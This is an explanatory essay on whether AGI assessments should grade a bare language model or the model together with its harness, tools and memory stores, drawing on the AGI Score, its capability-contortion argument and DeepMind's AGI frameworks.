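# Should AGI Assessments Test the Bare Model or the Model with Its Tools?

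## Models, tools and harnesses

An AGI scorecard is a set of tests that measures how close AI has come to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Some scorecards produce a single number. For example, the AGI Score that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in October 2025 runs from 0 to 100% and covers ten cognitive domains.

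A scorecard may be used to describe a mind's abilities, much as psychological tests describe a person's memory, reasoning and speed. It may also be used to forecast what AI can do in the world, such as which jobs it could take over or which computer networks it could break into. These purposes can call for different tests. For example, a psychologist who wants to know how well someone multiplies takes away the calculator, but an employer who needs the accounts done lets them use it.

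Current AI comes with many components that a tester could remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, which performs tasks such as prediction or generation, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components into something people can use. A scorecard therefore needs a unit of assessment, which may be a model alone, a model with its tools, a finished product or a group of agents.

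### Weights, context and written reasoning

A large language model is a neural network, a long calculation governed by billions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and further training shapes how it answers questions. The model stores what it retains from its training data, such as French grammar or the boiling point of ethanol, as patterns across these weights rather than as separate entries that a person could read.

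To use the model, software converts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and runs the calculation on them to produce more tokens. Engineers call this step inference, and they call the input tokens the context. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Recent models have large context windows. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 1,000,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The useful part of the window can be smaller, because models reason less well as the input grows, an effect known as context rot.

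Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought is ordinary output, and each new token is added to the text the model continues from. A model can therefore write down an intermediate result and use it several hundred words later. Developers often hide the reasoning and show users only the answer. Written reasoning uses nothing outside the network, but it takes time and space in the context window.

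### Tools, retrieval and memory stores

A tool is a function outside the network that the model can call, such as a web search or a calculator. In the mechanism Tirmazi and colleagues describe, software around the model places a description of each tool in the context, including its name and the inputs it accepts. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The software, rather than the model, then runs the function and adds the result to the model's next input.

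Code execution follows the same pattern. The model writes a program, an interpreter runs it, and the model receives the printed result as text. If the program multiplies two twelve-digit numbers, the interpreter does the multiplication.

Retrieval means finding stored or online text and placing it in the context before the model answers. The software may search automatically on every question, or the model may write its own search queries, which Anthropic's *Building effective agents* says current models can do. A memory store is a file or database outside the weights where a system saves information and later looks it up. It can outlast a conversation, and a person can correct its entries.

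### The harness and the agent loop

The software that connects these parts is the harness, also called a scaffold. It feeds the model its input, runs the tool calls and decides what to keep between steps. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) traces the word from the straps that join a draught horse to a cart, through the test harnesses of software engineering, to two current uses in AI. An evaluation harness runs a system against a fixed set of tasks and measures the results. An agent harness works during the task and turns a model into an agent, which acts on its surroundings over many steps. Claude Code, for example, is an agent harness, and Claude is the model inside it.

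The word "agent" has no settled definition either. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, under which agents independently accomplish tasks for a user, with Anthropic's, which requires a model to direct its own process and tool use. A program that always runs the same search and then asks a model to summarise the results might count as an agent under OpenAI's definition, but Anthropic would call it a workflow.

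Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is a good example of the loop because its code is public. Bolin (2026), writing from inside the company, explained how it works in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and Tirmazi and colleagues traced a session in which a user asks Codex to fix an error in main.py. One turn of that session runs as follows.

1. The harness assembles the input: standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's message. It sends all of this to the model.
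2. The model returns a short remark and a tool call that requests the contents of main.py.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the file's contents to the conversation.
4. The harness sends the longer conversation back. With the file now in its context, the model locates the fault on line 42 and requests an edit. The harness makes the edit and adds a confirmation.
5. The model requests a run of the program's tests. The harness runs them and adds the output.
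6. The exchange continues until the model returns a message with no tool call in it. The harness shows that message to the user, and the turn ends.

The model carries nothing over from one inference to the next. Codex resends the whole conversation each time, including earlier tool results, so the input grows with every step. One turn can involve hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes, so a long job can exhaust the context window.

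Harnesses handle the overflow through compaction, which replaces the long history with a shorter version so that work can continue. Most popular agents have the model write a summary. Some harnesses also delete old messages or the outputs of old tool calls. OpenAI runs its own compaction service, whose output includes an encrypted item. Bolin writes that this item preserves the model's understanding of the conversation, but users cannot read it to check.

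Compaction usually loses some information, and the harness has to choose what to drop before anyone knows the next question. In the main.py session, the test output is so long that it triggers compaction. If the shortened history keeps the plan for the fix but drops the test failures, the model may never repair what is still broken. Dropping the plan instead may leave the model without the fix it had already settled on. Harnesses often store the full transcript, but going back to it at every step would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that one fresh 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write.

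The same group tested Anthropic's compaction service on a set of 15,000 items. They told the service that every later question would be about whether an item belonged to the set, but the answers after compaction were still close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for testing set membership, made far fewer errors at the same size. A long list of arbitrary items is about the hardest thing for a summary to preserve, so the error rate probably does not carry over to ordinary conversations. The test does show that a system can permanently lose a fact without any change to the model's weights.

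### One phone number under four conditions

Suppose a user gave an assistant a friend's phone number last Tuesday and asks for it today. The assistant's design determines whether it can answer and where it would get the number.

(a) *Nothing.* The context holds only today's question, and the weights date from before Tuesday, so the number is nowhere in the system. The model can say it doesn't have the number, or it can give a plausible but wrong one.

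(b) *The whole conversation in context.* The harness kept Tuesday's transcript and sends it with today's question. The number is in the context as tokens, and the model copies it out. While it works, the network also caches intermediate calculations for those tokens. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, treats such caches as short-term memory that does not necessarily persist across separate interactions. If the transcript grows too long and compaction drops the number, the user is back in condition (a).

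(c) *A searchable memory store.* On Tuesday the system wrote the number to a database. Today the context starts with only the question. The model requests a search, and the harness runs it and adds the entry to the context. The number stays in the database and is also in the context while the model answers. This can fail in more ways than (b), because the system has to have saved the number and the search has to find the right entry.

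(d) *Weights updated since Tuesday.* The developer has trained the model further on Tuesday's conversation. The number is now stored in the weights, and the model produces it when given only the question, as it would produce the capital of France. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes changes to the original weights from small additional sets of weights, such as adapters, which a developer attaches without changing the original model.

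The user may read the same correct digits in (b), (c) and (d), but the conditions differ when the friend changes numbers. Anyone with access can edit the entry in (c), whereas in (d) the developer has to change the weights again and cannot easily confirm that the old number is gone. *MAPLE* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a user called Sarah, who prefers code examples to prose. She can see and delete her preference if it is stored as text, but if it is stored in the weights, it shapes answers smoothly and nobody can inspect it. A tester who marks only the answers cannot tell (b), (c) and (d) apart, and a rule against external stores excludes only (c).

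### A ladder of test conditions

The usual test setups can be roughly ordered by how much they give the model to work with. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review, finds that the field has moved in a similar order since 2022, with researchers treating capability first as a property of the weights, then of prompts and context, and increasingly of the harness.

| Test condition | What the model has to work with | What else affects the score |
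|---|---|---|
| One-pass answer | Its weights and the question | The wording of the question and the software that reads the answer |
| Written reasoning | Its own intermediate text as well | How much reasoning the tester allows |
| Provider context management | Retained reasoning and a compacted history | The developer's settings for what to keep |
| General tools | Search, a code interpreter, a terminal or a memory store | The quality of the tools and of what they can reach |
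| Task-specific harness | Tools, instructions and checks built for one kind of task | The engineers' knowledge of that task |
| Many agents | Several model instances that divide or check the work | How the system splits the job and merges the results |

Provider context management is the least familiar of these, because it adds no tool. The designers of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, chose a deliberately generic harness. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's own products retain the reasoning and compact the history, which gives the model access to more of its earlier work.

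A general tool becomes task-specific gradually, as engineers fit it to the job. When Anthropic built an agent for SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, its engineers spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. The model kept making mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, so the engineers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. This fitting can go much further. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) studied a harness that an automated method had produced for one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.0, using one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

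In a common multi-agent setup, one model breaks a job into parts, hands them to other instances and combines their results. A tester can end up testing a multi-agent system without planning to. For example, the basic agent that Pan and colleagues describe has a terminal as its only tool, but it can use the terminal to start new copies of itself.

This order is typical but not fixed. A tester can allow context management but forbid tools, as OpenAI did with its puzzle games, or give tools to a model that writes no reasoning.

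### Every test needs some harness

Even a one-pass test with no tools needs software around the model to pose the question and read the reply. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, lists the parts of an agent that are fixed code or text, separate from the weights, including the instructions in front of every question and the code that extracts an answer from the model's response. If the extraction code is written to read a single letter and the model writes a sentence, the test may mark a correct answer wrong.

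Even an outside tester who writes almost no code is grading the model plus whatever the server adds. Bolin explains that when a request arrives through OpenAI's interface, the company's server arranges it into a prompt and controls the content of the system message.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, formalizes how a score depends on the harness. A harness is a triple, h = (C, U, T), where C selects the instructions, tool descriptions and history that reach the model, U updates the record after each step, and T ends the run. An agent is the pair (m, h) of a model and a harness. The agent's score on a task x is Y = R(τ), where τ is the record of the run and R is the task's scoring rule, which gives a value from 0 to 1. The model m has no score by itself in this scheme. In a one-pass test, C passes the question to the model, U adds nothing, and T ends the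 run after the first response. Pan and colleagues likewise treat a single model call as a degenerate case of an agent call, with one step and no external action.

Macedo defines an agent harness more strictly. It must have a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the context and at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions, so the software behind a one-pass test does not qualify. This is a reasonable way to use the word "agent", but it does not solve the tester's problem, because the prompt and the extraction code still affect the result.

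Evaluators treat the pairing of model and harness in different ways. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, largely leaves agent evaluations to other guidance, on the grounds that scaffold and sandbox design raises extra questions of method (a sandbox is the sealed-off environment in which an agent acts). *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of how well agents organise scattered information, counts each pairing as a separate system, so nine models in five harnesses make 45 systems, each with its own result.

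A model can therefore be more or less bare, so the term "bare model" needs a convention. Here it means the trained network answering from its weights and the text it is given, with no external tools or data stores. This includes both one-pass answers and written reasoning. Context management by the provider is a borderline case, because the model calls no tool but software outside the network decides which text it is given.

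## The case for testing the bare model

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) makes a detailed case for switching tools off in an AGI test. Its 33 authors include AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, as well as Kevin McGrew, a specialist in measuring human intelligence. The paper defines AGI as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning breadth and depth of ability. The AGI Score turns this definition into a number.

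### How the AGI Score works

The score takes its structure from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human abilities, which most major clinical intelligence tests now follow. The theory grew out of more than a century of factor analysis, a statistical method for finding patterns in test results. Suppose a thousand people each take fifty short tests. People who know many words tend to do well at reading comprehension too, and people who can picture a rotated shape tend to do well at mazes. Factor analysis explains these correlations with a small number of hidden variables, called factors. In the usual model, a person's score on test i is

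x_i = λ_i1 f_1 + λ_i2 f_2 + … + ε_i

Each f is the person's level on one factor, such as visual processing. Each λ, called a loading, is how strongly test i relates to that factor, and ε_i is whatever the factors don't explain. CHC theory arranges the results in a hierarchy in which a few broad abilities each cover several narrow ones, such as induction or associative memory.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10 of the 100 points. Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, and a model earns points for these by passing a threshold. For example, a model earns the two commonsense points if it scores above 85% on a set of questions about everyday physics and above 80% on a set about everyday morality. In the speed domain, it must be at least as fast as the average well-educated adult.

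The framework is a list of task descriptions rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a model by hand, using the best tests available at the time, and two graders may reach different totals. The framework leaves out physical skills, and according to the paper, the score does not directly predict automation. The paper also distinguishes AGI from AI that could be dangerous sooner, such as AI that can run cyberattacks.

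### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

The authors graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from March 2023 and GPT-5 from August 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
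| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other activity | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Name round objects for 60 seconds; answer factual questions without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
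| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech recorded in a noisy pub | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Say at once which of two numbers is larger | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain gives GPT-5 a total of 57%, while an earlier version of the paper gives 58%. The extra point is in working memory, where that version's summary has 5 but its detailed breakdown adds up to 4.

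The largest gain between the two models was seven points in reasoning, followed by six each in mathematics and hearing. Both models scored zero on storage. Their weights were fixed after training, and the testers had to check what a model remembered in a new session, without earlier conversations in its context. The authors warn that a total can hide a gap like this, since a model that scored 90% overall but zero on storage would still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

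The scores are now mainly of historical interest. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists six models that set records on its capabilities index between November 2025 and June 2026, from Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5. Nobody seems to have published a full ten-domain profile for any model released in 2026, and in August 2026 the authors' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), where Hendrycks works, does test newer models. According to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, the CAIS dashboard tracks the industry's progress towards AGI and ranks models by their average score on a set of benchmarks. That average is a different measurement from the AGI Score, so it cannot show whether, for example, storage is still at zero.

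### Which tests switch tools off

The paper has no general rule about tools. Its appendices describe each test, and some descriptions include a note on tools.

| Part of the score | Points | Rule on tools |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 2 | Off |
| Arithmetic | 2 | Off |
| Working memory for text | 2 | Off |
| Long-term memory storage, all tests | 10 | Off |
| Hallucinations (made-up answers) | 4 | Off |
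| Current affairs | 1 | Search on |
| Science, social science, history, popular culture | 7 | None stated |
| Reading and writing | 10 | None stated |
| Algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 8 | None stated |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 10 | None stated |
| Working memory for sounds, images and combinations | 8 | None stated |
| Fluency in retrieving ideas and words | 6 | None stated; typically a 60-second limit |
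| Visual processing | 10 | None stated |
| Auditory processing | 10 | None stated |
| Speed | 10 | None stated; "thinking" time counts, virtual mouse allowed |

The tests that forbid tools carry 20 points, and the one test that allows search, on current affairs, carries one. For the other 79 points, a grader has to guess whether tools are allowed. The paper's explicit rules don't reveal a default, since the bans in five places would be unnecessary if tools were off by default, and the permission to search would be unnecessary if they were on.

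The gaps have some odd results. A grader must turn off the calculator when asking for 19 + 11, but nothing in the appendices forbids a computer algebra program for the calculus questions. The grader must also turn off search for a question about a falling bottle, while the chemistry questions have no rule.

The hearing tests specify only the form of the input and output, such as audio in and audio out. Speech recognition is worth four points, and a model earns them all if its word error rate is below 5.83% on clear recordings and below 12.69% on noisy ones. A language model could send the recording to a separate transcription program and pass without processing any sound itself. The appendices do not say whether that would count. Image generation raises the same problem, since a model could send the request to a separate image generator. The authors note that people often need tools to draw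 a complicated picture, but they include the task as a rough measure of the ability to turn an abstract idea into something visible.

The speed tests discourage tools without banning them. The grader times the whole response, including unnecessary delays, so a slow call to a calculator would add to the model's time. In one test, the model has to draw circles with a mouse. The authors allow a virtual mouse because they don't require an AGI to have a body, and they compare the mouse to the virtual keys a model uses to write. A virtual mouse is still software outside the network, although both models scored zero on the task.

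*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses competing definitions of AGI, finds a related gap. Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether it is enough for an AI to perform well when prompted. An explicit statement would settle this, and one more sentence could settle the default rule for tools.

### The capability-contortion argument

The authors' reason for distrusting some high scores is what they call capability contortions. A contortion uses a strength in one area to make up for a serious weakness in another, and the result can look like general ability when it is not. The argument has four steps:

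1. General intelligence means having the component abilities that make up human cognition.
2. An AI can succeed at many tasks without one of these abilities by using a workaround.
3. Workarounds are costly, and they fail on tasks that build up over days or weeks.
4. Anyone who gives full credit for workarounds will therefore misjudge how near AGI is.

The paper's main example is using a long context window in place of long-term storage. A programmer who wants help with a large project can put all the code into the context, along with a record of earlier work. The model can then answer as if it remembered the project. Hendrycks and colleagues object that this is inefficient and expensive, and that it can overload the model's attention, which relates one part of the text to another. They expect this approach to fail once a task needs days or weeks of accumulated material.

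The other example is retrieval in place of recall. A model that often makes up facts can give better answers by searching for them. According to the paper, this hides two weaknesses. The model still cannot reliably recall what its weights contain, and it still has no lasting memory of its own experience. The authors accept that retrieval can also work on private documents, but they say it remains a way of fetching facts from a database and cannot replace the "holistic, integrated memory" that real learning needs.

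### Does general intelligence require the component abilities?

The paper's one-sentence definition requires only that an AGI can match an educated adult, without specifying how. The requirement that it have each component ability comes from CHC theory, which is based on evidence from people.

That evidence does not automatically transfer to AI. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a factor loading records an association in a fitted model and does not reveal an internal mechanism. Loadings can show that people with good vocabularies also tend to read well, but not that vocabulary and reading use the same process in the brain, let alone in a neural network. The paper also holds that comparing different families of models requires separate evidence that the test items mean the same thing in each family.

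Hendrycks and colleagues concede part of this, acknowledging that reasoning tests strongly predict people's results on other cognitive tests but may not do so for AI. They gave the ten domains equal weight partly because they do not know which matter most in an AI system.

The list of domains is still a useful check on breadth. As *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes, psychologists fixed the structure in advance, so a developer cannot pass by choosing only the domains where its model does well. That is a good reason to test memory, but it does not settle whether a database may supply the memory.

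### Can an AI succeed without an ability?

The claim that workarounds exist is the easiest to accept. A calculator can produce the right answer for a model that multiplies badly, and a search engine can do the same for one that recalls facts badly. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts that models take without the internet. The AGI Score requires a rate below 5%. (Khoja is also one of the authors of the AGI Score paper.)

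Visual puzzles show why it can help to test an ability separately. Raven's Progressive Matrices ask people to find the rule behind a grid of shapes. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they got the puzzles as text descriptions instead of images. An engineer also found that models did much worse on a different set of logic puzzles when he enlarged them without changing the logic. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that perception is probably the models' main remaining problem. The AGI Score can reveal this problem because it gives two points for solving the Raven's puzzles in words and two for solving them as images.

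Suppose a developer adds a program that turns each puzzle image into text. The complete system might earn all four points, and the score would no longer show that the model sees poorly. The weakness would reappear whenever the program could not describe an image. Researchers who want to know what to fix therefore have a strong reason to test the model without the program, but the reason is weaker for users whose images the program handles well.

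### Do workarounds fail over days or weeks?

Hendrycks and colleagues give no data or citations for their claims about cost and failure. Khoja and Hiscott also give no measurements for their similar claim that long contexts are "not practical over weeks or months".

The claim is plausible for long contexts, given context rot and the cost of summarising long histories. How soon the window fills depends on the work. A user who adds 20,000 tokens a day would fill a one-million-token window in 50 days, while an agent that adds 50,000 an hour would fill it in 20 hours. The method therefore has no fixed time limit, and the limit could grow, since Khoja and Hiscott themselves note that models have become much cheaper and faster each year at the same level of performance.

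The argument also needs the claim about cost to apply to retrieval, but the paper makes that claim only about long contexts. Its objection to retrieval is that it hides a weakness. A database can keep a phone number for years at almost no cost, and the model reads only the entry it needs. Retrieval can fail in other ways, such as finding the wrong entry, but the paper does not show that these failures get worse after a week.

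Unreliability is also a problematic reason to ban tools, because a ban changes the score only when the workaround would have passed the test. If a workaround fails over a week, a week-long test will show it, and the system will lose points without a ban. The storage tests already include delays of 48 hours' or a week's worth of experience.

One argument for testing the bare model is that a test covers only a sample of the relevant tasks. If a woman can repeat a phone number after two days, she can probably also remember a conversation or a route through a building, because she uses the same general ability. A system that finds the number in a database may have no way to store the route. Passing with a database might therefore be weaker evidence of ability on untested tasks than passing without one.

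This is a better argument than cost, but nobody has yet supplied the evidence it depends on. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that a score used for prediction needs checking against new cases of the kind it is meant to predict. For the AGI Score, that would mean testing models with and without tools and seeing which results better predict performance on other tasks.

### Does crediting workarounds misjudge how near AGI is?

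Whether an assessment should give credit for workarounds depends on how AGI is defined, so evidence about workarounds cannot settle the question alone. If AGI means having every component ability, giving credit for a workaround will make AGI look closer than it is. But if it means being able to do what an educated adult can do, an assessment that refuses credit for a reliable workaround will make AGI look further away than it is.

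The choice of what to test affects forecasts. Khoja estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model with an AGI Score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model that scores zero on storage can reach at most 90%, so his forecast requires progress on storage. He and Hiscott think that ordinary research and engineering can probably close every other gap, but that storage needs a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models in 2024. If a database counted as storage, ordinary engineering might close some of that gap too, and Khoja might expect a score above 95% sooner.

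### Why is written reasoning allowed?

One objection is that "A Definition of AGI" applies its argument inconsistently. A model that writes out its reasoning before answering uses its strength in producing text to make up for what it cannot work out in one step, which fits the paper's definition of a capability contortion. Yet the paper tested GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, in which the software can choose between a quick answer and extended reasoning, so written reasoning probably contributed to some of GPT-5's points.

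Written reasoning is not an external tool, which explains why the bans do not cover it. But it could still be a contortion, because the paper's main example of a contortion, a long context window, is not an external tool either.

The time that written reasoning takes does not settle whether it is a contortion. The speed tests count "thinking" time, and the authors note that GPT-5 often takes a long time to answer in its thinking mode, so slow reasoning lowers a model's score there. But the other domains mostly don't penalize it. If taking a long time made something a contortion, a model that reasoned for an hour about a simple logic puzzle should lose its reasoning points as well.

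A better reply is that help is a problem only when it replaces the ability the test is supposed to measure. Abilities depend on one another, as the paper notes. Advanced mathematics, for example, uses both mathematical knowledge and reasoning, and nobody would call that cheating. This suggests a substitution rule, that a test of an ability should exclude anything that would let the system pass without that ability.

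The rule explains most of the authors' choices. A calculator replaces arithmetic, and search replaces recall. But writing out the steps of a deduction doesn't replace deduction, because the test measures the ability to work through those steps.

Working memory is a harder case. The test requires a model to hold a short list in "active attention" while changing it. A person who used pen and paper would be avoiding the test, and a model that writes down each new version of the list is doing much the same thing. The appendix bans only external tools, but under the substitution rule, the tester should also stop the model from writing intermediate steps.

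Current affairs does not fit the rule either. The test is meant to measure knowledge of recent events, and search replaces that knowledge. The authors may have allowed search because a model with fixed weights cannot know about events after its training and already loses points for this under storage. But they do not give that reason.

### Why an adapter but not a database?

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a real long-term memory might be an added module, such as a LoRA adapter, that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it has new experiences. LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies its input x by a table of weights W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA leaves W unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller tables, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that the layer computes

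(W + BA)x

Training changes only A and B. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 8, W contains about 16.8 million numbers and the adapter contains 65,536. A developer can save the adapter as a separate file, remove it, or replace it with another.

This makes it puzzling that the authors would accept an adapter as memory but treat a database as a workaround. Both are added parts that can sit in their own files, and either could preserve a phone number from last Tuesday. The paper says that current models lack "a persistent, updatable store for private interactions and evolving contexts", which fairly describes a database of past conversations.

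The best reply available from the paper's text is that an adapter is more closely integrated with the model than a database is. A database entry affects the model only when software finds it and puts it in the context, and the model has to read it again each time. The authors complain that models without continual learning must relearn their context in every interaction. An adapter is part of the calculation for every token, so nothing has to be searched for or reread. It could also change how the model approaches a new problem in a way that a stored sentence might not. For example, if a user taught the model a new method for cleaning data, the adapter might make it better at similar methods too.

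This is a real difference, but it doesn't always separate the two designs. A harness can put a user's preferences at the start of every conversation, so they affect every answer without a search. An adapter could store one phone number without usefully affecting anything else. A tester who used integration as a rule would need to measure it, perhaps by checking whether learning one procedure helps the system with related ones. The authors propose no such test, and a database might pass one.

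A simpler rule, the weights rule, would depend on where the memory is. The tester would count the model's weights, including any adapter, and whatever the model writes for itself, including its reasoning, but would exclude information that other software stores or computes, such as the database. This rule does not exclude long contexts, because the text is already in the model's input, so the tester would also need the substitution rule. The authors in effect apply the substitution rule when they start a new session for the storage tests.

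Together the two rules are clear enough to use, but the resulting test would be stricter than the published one. It would turn off search for current affairs and stop a model from using a separate program to transcribe speech. It would also supply a rule for most of the 79 points that have no stated rule. The justification for the weights rule is weak. The paper objects to workarounds because they are expensive, unreliable or poorly integrated, but a memory can have any of these faults whether it is in the weights or in a database. A tester who adopts the rule is choosing to measure the network by itself, and still has to justify that choice.

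## The case for grading the whole system

Some definitions of AGI concern only what a system can achieve, not how it does so. Under such a definition, a database that reliably preserves a phone number counts as memory even if the network's weights don't change. Anyone who accepts such a definition has a reason to grade the tool-augmented system (the model with its harness, tools and data stores).

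### Definitions based on results

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a widely cited framework from Google DeepMind, compared nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them. One is to focus on capabilities rather than processes, so an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. Another is to focus on potential rather than deployment, which means a system that demonstrably can do the required tasks counts as AGI even if its developer never releases it. A third is ecological validity, which means tests should resemble tasks people value in real life.

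The framework ranks systems against adults who have the relevant skill. A "Competent AGI" performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and an "Expert AGI" reaches the 90th percentile. In September 2023, the framework placed ChatGPT one level below Competent.

None of the six principles mentions tools. The first seems to imply that a right answer from a calculator is as good as one from the model's weights, but the authors don't draw that conclusion.

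OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It has no rule about tools either, but the wording suggests that they count, since it refers to systems and most paid work requires tools. A system that passed every difficult decision to a person would not be "highly autonomous", so it would not qualify, however good its results. Morris and colleagues like that the definition doesn't depend on how a system works, but they object that some abilities, such as emotional intelligence, may have no clear market value, and that a system has to be deployed before it produces any economic value.

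### Google DeepMind's tool rule

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer framework from the same company, does recommend a rule, which is to evaluate the system as a whole, "including any built-in tools or modules". Morris and two other co-authors of *Levels of AGI* also worked on this paper. The framework divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory and social cognition, and compares a system with a sample of people on each.

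The authors expect testing a model by itself to become harder, because developers often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may not be separable. They also think the results would become less and less informative about how the system performs in use. They don't think a system should be excluded for having modules, since the human brain has modules too.

The paper does not define "built-in". A search engine that a company includes in its chatbot presumably qualifies. If a customer connects the same search engine to the same model, the combination may work identically, but it is unclear whether the search engine is still built in. A tester could avoid the problem by listing the system's components before the test.

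Two abilities on the paper's list also support testing systems with their tools. The first is tool use itself, which a test without tools cannot measure and which is not among the ten domains of the AGI Score. The second is memory, because Burnell and colleagues deliberately ignore how a system implements it and ask only how well the system keeps track of information over time.

### The argument and its premises

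Proponents of grading the whole system argue that AGI matters because of what it can do, and that what an AI can do depends on the assembled system, including its tools. We still credit people with their work when they rely on notebooks, calculators and libraries. On this view, an AGI assessment should therefore grade the assembled system.

The first premise holds for many purposes. Most of the reasons Morris and colleagues give for caring about AGI, such as its effects on jobs and military power, depend on what AI systems accomplish. But researchers also want to know why a system fails. Burnell and colleagues treat tests of cognitive abilities as a way to explain failures, and they want separate tests of real work to guide deployment decisions. The argument for including tools is much stronger for tests of real work.

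An AI system's capabilities may also matter more than whether it is AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends basing policy on specific dangerous capabilities, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology, instead of an AGI threshold. A government that took this advice would still want to test systems with all their tools, but it would have little use for their total AGI scores.

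What "can do" includes is also unclear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a developer could have an AGI-level system in-house for some time before legal or strategic constraints allow wide use. Under the principle of potential over deployment, that system counts immediately. But the same model might be able to do more next month if an engineer writes a better harness. Nobody can test a harness that doesn't exist yet, so a grade has to apply to a particular model and harness on a particular date.

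The second premise, that results depend on the whole system, is hard to deny, but it does not show that only the whole system should be graded. A car's speed depends on its engine and its tyres, yet a mechanic can test the engine separately. Testing it separately is especially useful if the same engine goes into many cars, as the same model goes into many products. The claim that testers cannot isolate the model is a forecast. For now, they can still switch off the tools on many models, even if the developer's server adds instructions they can't see.

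The argument is most intuitive as a comparison with people. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) compares testing a tool-using model without its tools to measuring a literate person's intelligence while forbidding them to write. He attributes the growth in human cognitive power over the last 50,000 years to tools such as writing and mathematical notation, since the brain has hardly changed.

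This is a good reason to treat work done with tools as real work, but it doesn't make a closed-book memory test a mistake. Krakauer accepts that his argument also applies to people, and he wants them to take the comparison tests with their usual tools.

He also offers statistical evidence that models now use tools for procedural work. In his data, the general factor, which measures how much models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, shifted towards tests that require a lot of knowledge. This is weak evidence that tools played a role. The main analysis covers 19 models, and the largest shift came from adding one model, DeepSeek V3. Krakauer himself notes that researchers designed these tests for models without tools, so the scores are a poor guide to what tools contribute.

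### Three versions of the human baseline

A claim that AI has reached human level needs a human baseline, which is the performance of particular people under particular conditions. The frameworks differ in whose performance they use. Morris and colleagues use adults with the relevant skill, so they would judge an AI's English writing only against that of people fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. The Charter refers only to "humans".

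The aids these people are allowed to use can matter as much as who they are. Neither DeepMind paper reports scores for people with and without aids, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a bare model answers 15 of 20 history questions correctly, and the same model with web search answers 19.

| What the people may use | Their median score | Bare model (15) | Model with search (19) |
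|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed book) | 8 | Well above the median | Well above the median |
| Their own notes | 14 | Just above | Well above |
| A computer with web search | 19 | Below | Equal |

The AI may do better than people at history, about as well, or worse, depending on which aids each side has. To find out how much history each side knows, it is natural to compare the bare model with people taking a closed-book test. An employer who wants to know whether the system could do a researcher's job should compare a model that can search with people who can use computers. Comparing a model that can search with people taking a closed-book test is the hardest to defend, because it gives the AI an aid that the people could have used too.

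Notes are an intermediate case. A person has to choose what to write down and understand it well enough to find it again, so a test with notes still depends partly on what they learned. A computer with web search lets them answer questions about subjects they have never studied.

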